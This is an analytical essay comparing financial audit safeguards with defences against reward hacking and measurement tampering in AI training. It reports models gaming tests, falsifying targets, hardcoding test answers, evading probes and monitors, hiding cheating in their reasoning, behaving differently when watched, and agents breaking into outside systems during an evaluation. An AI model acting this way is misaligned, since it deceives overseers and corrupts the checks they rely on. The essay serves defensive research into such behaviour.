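ACE does not use the individual measurements on the untrusted examples, so it might still work against a system skilled enough never to leave a failed attempt behind. However, the developer has to assume a minimum rate at which the two classifiers disagree. Daniels and colleagues assumed 10 per cent, about the actual share of fakes in their data, but a developer who suspects tampering would not know that share. The classifiers can also learn to disagree about something irrelevant, such as the length of a story.

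### Is tampering easier to detect than other errors?

*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, by the researchers behind the benchmark, argues that detecting tampering is a narrower version of a problem studied by a team at OpenAI, in which a weak supervisor has to train a stronger AI system. A weak supervisor can be wrong for many reasons, but in measurement tampering its measurements would be sufficient if nobody interfered with them, so it only needs to detect the interference.

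A detector might look for evidence of failed tampering, which can appear when one camera shows an empty vault and the other does not. A system that never tampers leaves no such evidence. The detector might also use the reason the measurements agree. When the diamond is there, its presence explains all three results. When it is missing, something else has to make each measurement indicate that it is there, and a model that predicts the results may have to represent that difference.

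Both features have parallels in the accounting cases. Wirecard's trustee once told the auditor that he held nothing, so the deception failed that time and left evidence. A genuine bank letter matches the ledger because the money exists, while Parmalat's forged letter matched because the same people wrote both. Auditors can see only the match, but a detector with access to a model's internal workings might identify the reason for it.

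The researchers admit they have no precise definition of the structure they rely on, so they cannot always tell whether a particular dataset has it. The claim that tampering is easier to detect is therefore more a promising hypothesis than a result.

The benchmark's reviewer raised the more basic objection that developers cannot build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they will want AI systems to do. If he is right, even a perfect tampering detector would apply only to the minority of tasks that have such measurements.

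The researchers' own examples suggest that both sides are partly right. People can check an AI system that runs a power plant against results such as whether the plant produced electricity. The researchers concede that in AI safety research, people may be unable to recognise good work until the whole problem is solved, and that a tampering detector would not notice a system that quietly did poor work. Similarly, an auditor can use a bank's own records to establish whether cash exists, but no letter can establish what Parmalat's stake in the Epicurum fund was worth. The objection limits the tasks for which tampering detection is useful, but does not show that it fails on those tasks.

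#### Training against the detector

Several commenters on the essay were instead worried that if developers lower the score whenever the detector finds tampering, they reward a system both for not tampering and for tampering in ways the detector misses. One predicted that a sufficiently capable system would eventually settle on undetected tampering.

Suppose a system tampers in 1,000 of its attempts and the detector catches 950 of them. Training makes attempts like those 950 rarer, but it reinforces the other 50 because they scored well. After enough rounds, nearly all the remaining tampering may go undetected. The detector's success rate would have fallen from 95 per cent to almost zero, even though the detector had not changed. Peregrine's owner adapted to new audit checks in much the same way.

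The reply in the discussion was that a detector might be harder to evade if it reads the model's internal workings rather than only its output. If altering a measurement and doing the task well remain very different inside the model, a fixed detector could continue to distinguish them as the model improves.

Another commenter doubted that they would remain different. There is a gradual progression from writing a report that satisfies a human rater to writing one that manipulates the rater, and there may be no clear point at which the model's internal workings change. The defender accepted that a grey area exists but hoped that enough analysis of the measurements would prevent catastrophic behaviour in that area.

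A third suggestion was to first train the system where only honest behaviour earns rewards, so that it would have no reason to start tampering later. The defender answered that developers need this kind of training precisely when they want strategies that people have not thought of, and that a search wide enough to find those is likely to find tampering too.

The 2023 experiment cannot settle this argument because Roger and colleagues used fixed examples and acknowledged that nothing in them was under pressure to evade the detectors. High scores on their data show that some tampering is recognisable before anyone has tried to hide it from those detectors. They recommended training a system with an incentive to tamper, which would be a much more informative test.

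### Judges that share a weakness

Many training signals come from judges instead of tests or cameras. One such judge is a reward model, an AI model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Another system then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and some of those answers exploit its mistakes. Using several reward models should help if they make different mistakes.

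In the 2023 paper *Helping or Herding?*, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues compared groups of reward models trained separately from the beginning with groups that shared their early training and differed only in the final stage. Both did better than a single reward model, and separate training from the beginning helped more. But neither stopped the system being trained from exploiting errors that all the reward models in a group shared.

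The reward models agreed without anyone altering them or falsifying their scores. Training produced answers that all of them overrated, much as a false invoice might get past every clerk in an office because they had all taken the same course.

Different language models can share mistakes too, which is why majority votes helped only partly in the programming experiments by Nogueira and colleagues. Those programs were not written to fool anyone, so the result covers shared errors in ordinary work and may understate the shared errors that a system trained against the judges could find.

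Even judges with separate weaknesses can all approve the same bad answer if the system makes enough attempts. Suppose each of three judges approves one bad answer in ten, independently of the others. All three will then approve about one bad answer in a thousand. A person who submits a single bad answer will almost certainly be caught, but a training process that tries 5,000 should find about five that pass, and it then makes answers like those more common. If the judges share a flaw that 5 per cent of bad answers exploit, the process will find about 250.

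An auditor's usual calculation doesn't account for selection among many attempts, because a company normally sends one set of accounts and gets one set of replies. It cannot submit thousands of versions and keep the one that every bank happens to confirm. Training does something close to that, so three approvals are weaker evidence during training than they would be for an answer chosen at random.

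*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment that selects training prompts by how much judges disagree about the answers. The system produces at least two answers to each prompt, and all the judges score them. The researchers put the scores on a common scale, using separate prompts so that this adjustment cannot affect the result, and then use the prompts on which the judges differ most for further training.

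The design includes comparisons to rule out simpler explanations. One uses the same amount of training on prompts that weren't selected for disagreement. Another uses prompts with the same range of starting scores as the selected ones, in case the selected prompts are merely harder. According to the protocol, judges may also disagree more about long answers, so an apparent benefit from disagreement could come from length instead.

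Checking the answers on which judges disagree is a sensible way to find errors, because when two judges contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. But this method would miss an answer that fools every judge equally. Similarly, an auditor who investigated only the confirmation letters that differed from the books would have looked into the honest replies at Satyam and Peregrine, which the real auditors did not do. That auditor would never have questioned Parmalat's forged letter, because it matched the books.

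### What models have been observed to do

AI models have gamed evaluations that were not designed to study tampering. In June 2026 METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, reported that one model's score could be many times higher or lower depending on how METR treated the model's cheating.

Every way of scoring a task on which a model cheated has a drawback. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, while counting it as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Leaving the task out avoids both mistakes but shrinks the test, and if models cheat mostly on hard tasks, the score on the remaining easy ones will overstate their ability. When the choice of scoring rule changes a score severalfold, the score reflects the evaluator's rules as much as the model's ability.

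The finding is good evidence that a capable model can game a scorer often enough to spoil a measurement, but much weaker evidence that models make several measurements agree on something false. METR could compare different treatments of cheating only because it had recognised the cheating, so at least one source other than the scorer still showed what had happened.

A clear case of the more serious behaviour would be a coding system that falsified its tests, its log and a second model's review together. There is little evidence that this happens. Roger and colleagues wrote or generated their examples, and Daniels and colleagues reused them. Eisenstein and colleagues did observe training that led several judges to the same wrong answer, but through a weakness the judges already shared. A system that games one scorer could plausibly go on to corrupt several, because training that rewards agreement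 favours whatever produces it, but these studies do not show how often this happens.

Evaluators could easily miss an AI system that falsifies several measurements at once. An evaluator who finds a passing test and a contradictory log can record an attempt at cheating. If the system had also changed the log and misled the reviewing model, the evaluator would probably record a success. Counts of detected cheating are therefore a poor measure of how often a system has made every source agree, just as the enforcement files on false confirmations omit the frauds that nobody discovered.

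## Which audit safeguards carry over to AI training signals

An auditor who suspects that a company controls its own evidence can write to a bank that the company does not control. AI developers can do something similar during training, and researchers have tested several versions since 2025. Most people who compare financial auditing with AI oversight, however, ask how outsiders should check AI companies.

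### Existing comparisons

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) compares a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks, to a financial statement, and the developer's safety and security measures to internal controls, which an auditor should test. It concludes from Wirecard and from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, that an audit firm that depends on a few large clients has a financial reason not to upset them. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) also blames the Enron failure on formulaic standards, and calls for outside reviewers with independence, access and a "searching attitude".

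*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses the Wirecard fraud to argue that audits to fixed standards can miss fraud, and that AI needs scrutiny from people, such as journalists, who are not bound by those standards. This is partly right, since the Financial Times published its doubts months before the banks disowned the accounts. But EY had also skipped the ordinary audit step of asking the bank for confirmation.

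A column in Accounting Today, a trade magazine, addresses training more directly. It notes that a bank's auditors test the system that processes transactions instead of examining millions of them one by one, and argues that AI auditors should likewise examine the training objectives and the reward model. Satyam shows the danger of testing only the system, since its auditors relied on controls that the fraudsters ran.

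All these proposals concern audits of companies or their systems. The matches below between audit procedures and ways of scoring an AI system's work are inferences from the accounting cases.

### One task, three false records

Suppose a developer is training a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software. One task is to write a program that reads a shop's orders and prints what each customer owes, allowing for returned goods. The agent writes the program, a set of tests and a progress report. A script runs the tests, a second AI model grades the report, and the two results make up the training signal.

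One customer bought 100 lamps at $12 each and sent 30 back, so she owes $840. The program ignores returns and prints $1,200. The agent runs it and copies $1,200 into a test as the expected answer. The test passes, and the report lists bills with returns as correct.

The program, the test and the report now agree because all three contain the same mistake. The work scored well, so training makes the agent more likely to write tests this way again. An agent could also get the same score by altering the script that runs the tests.

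| Safeguard | Audit counterpart | What it blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer collects its own evidence | The auditor picks the items and controls requests and replies | Forged replies and diverted requests; here, tests the agent wrote or changed | Someone must write good hidden tests |
| The scorer works out the answer before seeing the agent's | Blank-form confirmation | Agreement with a figure nobody has checked | There must be a second way to find the answer |
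| The scorer examines the program, not the report | Viewing a balance in the bank's own system | A false account of the facts, as from a complicit respondent | Running a program takes longer than reading about it |
| The judge has different training from the agent | A respondent with no ties to the company | Common influence through shared blind spots | The most different judge may be less capable |
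| Experts check a random few cases thoroughly | Detailed testing of a sample | Errors that every cheap check accepts | Each check is expensive, and most cases get none |
| The score waits for a real outcome | Seeing whether the customer later paid | Convincing records of something that never happened | Delay, and doubt about which action caused the result |

### Hidden tests and independent answers

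A hidden test with the answer $840 would expose the faulty program, as long as the agent could not access the machine that ran the test. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, holds back 30 per cent of the tests for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agent. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 larger tasks, ranging from writing a small program that reads data files to writing an entire operating system. Its visible tests check features one at a time, and its hidden tests check them in combination.

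Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. On jobs of under 10,000 lines, their pass rate on hidden tests was at most 21 percentage points lower. On jobs of over 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. One agent was supposed to build a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, but instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

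Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the developers wanted. Some of it may be ordinary failure, since weaker models had larger gaps and a weak programmer can honestly fail to make features work together. In either case, the program's score on the visible tests was too high.

The scorer could also calculate the customer's bill from the orders before reading the program's answer. This is safer than a blank-form confirmation, because the person filling in the form may know the figure in the books.

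Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained a small model on puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model also wrote the file that stated the target, and it cheated mainly by changing the target to match the result of its own calculation. A weak check accepted this cheat because it compared the calculation with the model's copy of the target, while a strong check used the original target and rejected it.

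Judges without an answer key can be as easy to satisfy as a clerk who signs off on a figure already filled in. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites an experiment in which Zhou trained models on school mathematics with such judges. The judges passed more answers as training went on, but the models did not become more accurate. Answer keys are common in mathematics but rare for open-ended work, so this safeguard is often unavailable there.

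### Reading the program instead of the report

The second model in the example read only the agent's report, much as EY read a trustee's letters about money at a bank. AS 2310 lets auditors view a balance in the bank's own records. Similarly, a judge could check the billing program by entering the lamp order and reading the total on the screen.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, compares judges for web pages. Some judged from screenshots and source code, while another used a browser to click buttons and fill in forms. Models trained with the first kind wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. Models trained with the judge that used the pages kept their code at a stable length and did better on separate tests. The team had this judge plan all its clicks in advance, because letting it explore freely cost too much and compounded its errors.

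Reading an agent's written reasoning does not replace inspecting the program. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained on a flawed score exploited it in at least 59 per cent of coding attempts, and a monitor that read their reasoning was poor at identifying those attempts. In some runs the reasoning shrank to a few words.

However, the finished program does not show how the agent produced it. *The Verification Horizon* reports that in about 4 per cent of attempts to repair software, the agent retrieved an existing solution. These attempts passed the tests 72 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for all attempts. To detect such retrieval, developers need a log of the agent's actions that the environment writes and the agent cannot edit.

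### Judges with different blind spots

An auditor looks for a respondent with no ties to the company. An AI judge's ties to the agent can include shared training data and methods, which can give both the same blind spots. If both tend to overlook returned goods, the judge may read the program carefully and still approve the $1,200 bill.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more of the same mistakes when they share a developer or basic design, and when they are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors become more similar as models improve. A judge from a rival company may therefore be less independent than it looks.

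Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how correlated AI judges' errors are by asking the judges to pick the better of two answers when the right choice was known. Among leading models, the errors of judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

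Adding five small judges to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to about 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, on the measure Clemen and Winkler used for dependent estimates. A majority vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, but three of the leading models did slightly better on their own, at 93.3 per cent. Adding different judges therefore helps only if they are also accurate enough. Adding more leading models helps little. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a study by Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes.

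These figures come from fixed sets of answers. Training may be a harder test, because in Zhou's experiment the wrong answers that passed one family of judges also passed others.

Developers can also give another model a reason to object. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a critic argued against its answers to a weaker judge from the same model family. The judge remained reliable throughout training, whereas the model quickly learned to exploit it when there was no critic. McKesson's foreign customers could have provided a similar check, since they had good reason to object to bills for goods they never bought. The researchers warn that the critic may also learn to mislead the judge unless the training rules restrain it.

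### Expensive checks on a few cases

Suppose an experienced programmer needs an hour to check a billing program thoroughly. The developer can then have only a small share of the agent's attempts checked this way.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers need some outside information of this kind. An automatic scorer could accept exactly the same programs in two possible worlds, one where they all work and one where some do not. Every score and every adjustment to the model would be the same in both, so developers cannot tell which world they are in by analyzing the training record.

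Moya and colleagues then trained a model to replace the digits in a sequence, with a scorer that looked at only the last two digits. By the end, the scorer accepted 99.4 per cent of the answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. In another version, they checked a random quarter of the accepted answers in full and used the results to correct the training, and the model got 95.2 per cent right. Because they designed the task to invite cheating, the experiment shows how large the effect can be but doesn't measure how common it is.

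Li and colleagues had less success with random checks. They trained a model on programming problems where it could supply its own test routine, and it cheated on about a quarter of its answers at the start. The researchers then checked a third of the passing answers. When they picked problems at random, cheating rose to between 36 and 52 per cent of answers, compared with 53 per cent without any checks. When they started with the problems with the fewest passing attempts, cheating almost disappeared, and they used about half as many checks.

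Some rough arithmetic suggests why the random checks failed. A passing answer scored 3.5, an honest failure 0.5 and a detected cheat −2.5. With a one-in-three chance of detection, a cheat earned on average

3.5 − (1/3 × 6) = 1.5

which is three times as much as an honest failure. At these scores, cheating stops paying only when the chance of detection reaches one half.

The order of the checks mattered because this training method compares each answer with others to the same problem. If only one of 16 answers passes, its adjusted score is 3.75, but if 12 pass, each gets about 0.56. A cheating answer therefore influences the model far more when it is the only one to pass, and catching it then does more good.

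Auditors also concentrate on risky items, but people can prepare for checks they can predict. When Li and colleagues gave detected cheats the same score as honest failures, cheating spread to problems that many attempts passed, which the researchers were not checking. Some random checks are a sensible precaution against this. Random checks also worked when the researchers enlarged the corrections to make up for unchecked cases, although the model then solved fewer of the number puzzles.

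These experiments used small models, short training runs and a strong check that was always right. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes audits during the training of a commercial model. Attempts confirmed as cheating scored zero and stayed below 2 per cent of the total. That figure excludes any cheating the checks missed.

### Waiting for the outcome

An auditor who doubts an invoice can wait to see whether the customer pays. The shop in the example will learn about the $1,200 bill when the customer complains, perhaps weeks later. By then the agent will have made thousands of other attempts, and the developers will have to work out which of its actions caused the complaint.

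*The Verification Horizon* describes a quicker version, which learns from what software engineers type after a coding assistant has done some work. Excluding the opening requests, 20 per cent of their messages showed dissatisfaction and 3.5 per cent showed approval. Training on this feedback improved results on five of the team's own benchmarks, by 13.3 points on one. But an AI judge had to interpret the messages, and an engineer who moves on to the next request may not have noticed a fault yet. Later outcomes are probably more useful for finding which easy-to-run checks are unreliable than for scoring every attempt.

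### Where training differs from an audit

A company that invents a bank balance does so on purpose, so auditors can look for motives, such as a loan that depends on the balance. Training can reinforce a false record without any motive, as with the agent that copied $1,200 into its test. Developers have to expect training to find weaknesses in any task where cheating is easier than doing the work.

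Training also repeats its checks far more often than auditors do. Wasendorf, Peregrine's owner, fooled his auditors for nearly twenty years, or about twenty annual audits. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda trained models on programming problems for 400 steps of 256 answers each, or about 102,000 attempts. With that many attempts, even the rare kind of answer that gets past every check is likely to turn up.

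Developers have a large advantage over auditors because they control the environment. They can put the tests out of the agent's reach, plant tasks whose answers they know and run the same task again. Grant Thornton could not rerun Parmalat's 2002 to check whether it would receive the same letter. Before training, the Qwen team removed later changes from each software project's history because they might contain the solution, and cut off internet access for tasks that did not need it.

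Developers' control is incomplete, because a capable agent may find a way out. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Wong and colleagues mention this among incidents that people have suggested reward hacking might explain. Developers also have a commercial interest in high scores, which an outside auditor should not share.

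Nothing in training corresponds closely to fear of prison. Confirmation can deter a manager who has never been caught, but a penalty in training works mainly by changing the model after it is caught cheating. Li and colleagues tried to make up for rare checks with severe penalties. They checked a tenth of passing answers, and cheating fell for a while and then returned.

Some models behave better when they think someone is watching. In *Propensities Please* (2026), a model cheated on 3 per cent of tasks when it appeared to be monitored and on 16 per cent when it did not. Further training on specially written documents raised these figures to 32 and 58 per cent, so the restraint can weaken. An announced inspection is also a poor guide to how such a model behaves the rest of the time.

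### When the detector becomes part of the score

If a developer deducts points whenever a good detector finds a false record, the agent may learn to evade the detector.

Wong and colleagues tested how often this goes wrong. They trained a small language model on programming problems with a known loophole and ran each version of the experiment ten times. The detectors included a probe that read the model's internal numbers and a larger language model that read its answers. Most runs with a simple penalty still ended in reward hacking. The model first turned to cheating that the probe already missed, and later its internal workings changed so that the probe missed more. With the language model as detector, more of the cheating came with explanations that made it look legitimate.

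A detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. The researchers built artificial detectors that knew the truth but gave a wrong answer at random in 10 or 30 per cent of cases. These did as well as or better than real detectors that had started out at least as accurate. Random mistakes are equally likely whatever the style of cheating, but a detector with a consistent blind spot misses the same trick every time. In the auditor's formula, random mistakes resemble *q*, which shrinks as checks accumulate, and a consistent blind spot resembles *c*, which does not.

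Low rates of cheating can also be misleading. A probe built from the cheating in three earlier runs largely suppressed cheating in seven new ones. Yet the model's internal workings shifted away from the probe about as much as they had with the detectors that failed. Developers who looked only at the remaining cheating would have missed that the model was learning to evade the probe. Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed more cheating but also raised the risk of teaching evasion. Wong and colleagues cite similar 2025 work by Baker and colleagues, in which penalties based on a model's written reasoning could leave the cheating in place and teach the model to disguise it.

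The Qwen team reports a much better result. It penalised suspicious actions during training and had a reviewer regularly look for new shortcuts to penalise. Successes obtained by shortcuts fell from 28.6 to 0.6 per cent of attempts, and clean successes rose from 40.2 to 60.5 per cent. But the team used the same monitor to set the penalties and to classify successes, so a success obtained by a shortcut the monitor missed would have counted as clean. The regular reviews make this less likely, but a separate check that played no part in training would have been stronger evidence.

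#### The case for keeping some checks back

Suppose a developer trains 100 systems, and 20 of them cheat. A detector catches 90 per cent of the cheating systems and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the honest ones. If the developer uses the detector only after training and discards every system it flags, 72 honest systems and two cheating ones remain, so fewer than 3 per cent of those left cheat.

Suppose the detector had been part of the score all along. At best, the penalty would have made most of the 20 systems honest. At worst, all 20 would have learned to pass the detector's check, so a fifth of the systems would still cheat and the detector would flag nothing. A developer with no other check could not tell the two outcomes apart.

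Peregrine is a close parallel. Wasendorf had learned to forge replies to paper confirmations but had no chance to prepare for electronic ones. Later fraudsters know about electronic confirmations, just as a model trained against a detector has been exposed to it many times.

There are also good arguments for training on what detectors find. A developer who never acts on those findings will go on producing systems with a known fault. Wong and colleagues found that better-designed penalties reduced reward hacking in two other settings, medical advice and short biographies, in some cases to its level before training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* accepts that training on imperfect measures of good behaviour can produce good behaviour, and that a few results suggest it may be safe when the detectors are strong and varied enough. But it warns that such training also favours hidden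 misbehaviour, and that a measure is much more useful for evaluation if it has played no part in training.

A check can become unreliable even if it is kept out of training. In Zhou's experiment, answers optimized to satisfy one family of judges also fooled judges that were not used in the optimization. A held-back check should therefore work differently from the checks in the training score. If a language model reads the agent's answers during training, having a second one read the same answers afterwards is a weak check, and running the finished program on new orders is a better one. A held-back check can also become less reliable if developers keep adjusting the training until a system passes it.

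When a held-back check finds cheating, the developers can repair the task instead of adding the check to the score. Xiaomi used its audits to find weaknesses in the training environments and restrict access to them. In the billing example, this would mean removing the agent's access to the expected answers. Copying $1,200 into a test would then earn no reward, and the check that found the problem would still be new to the agent.
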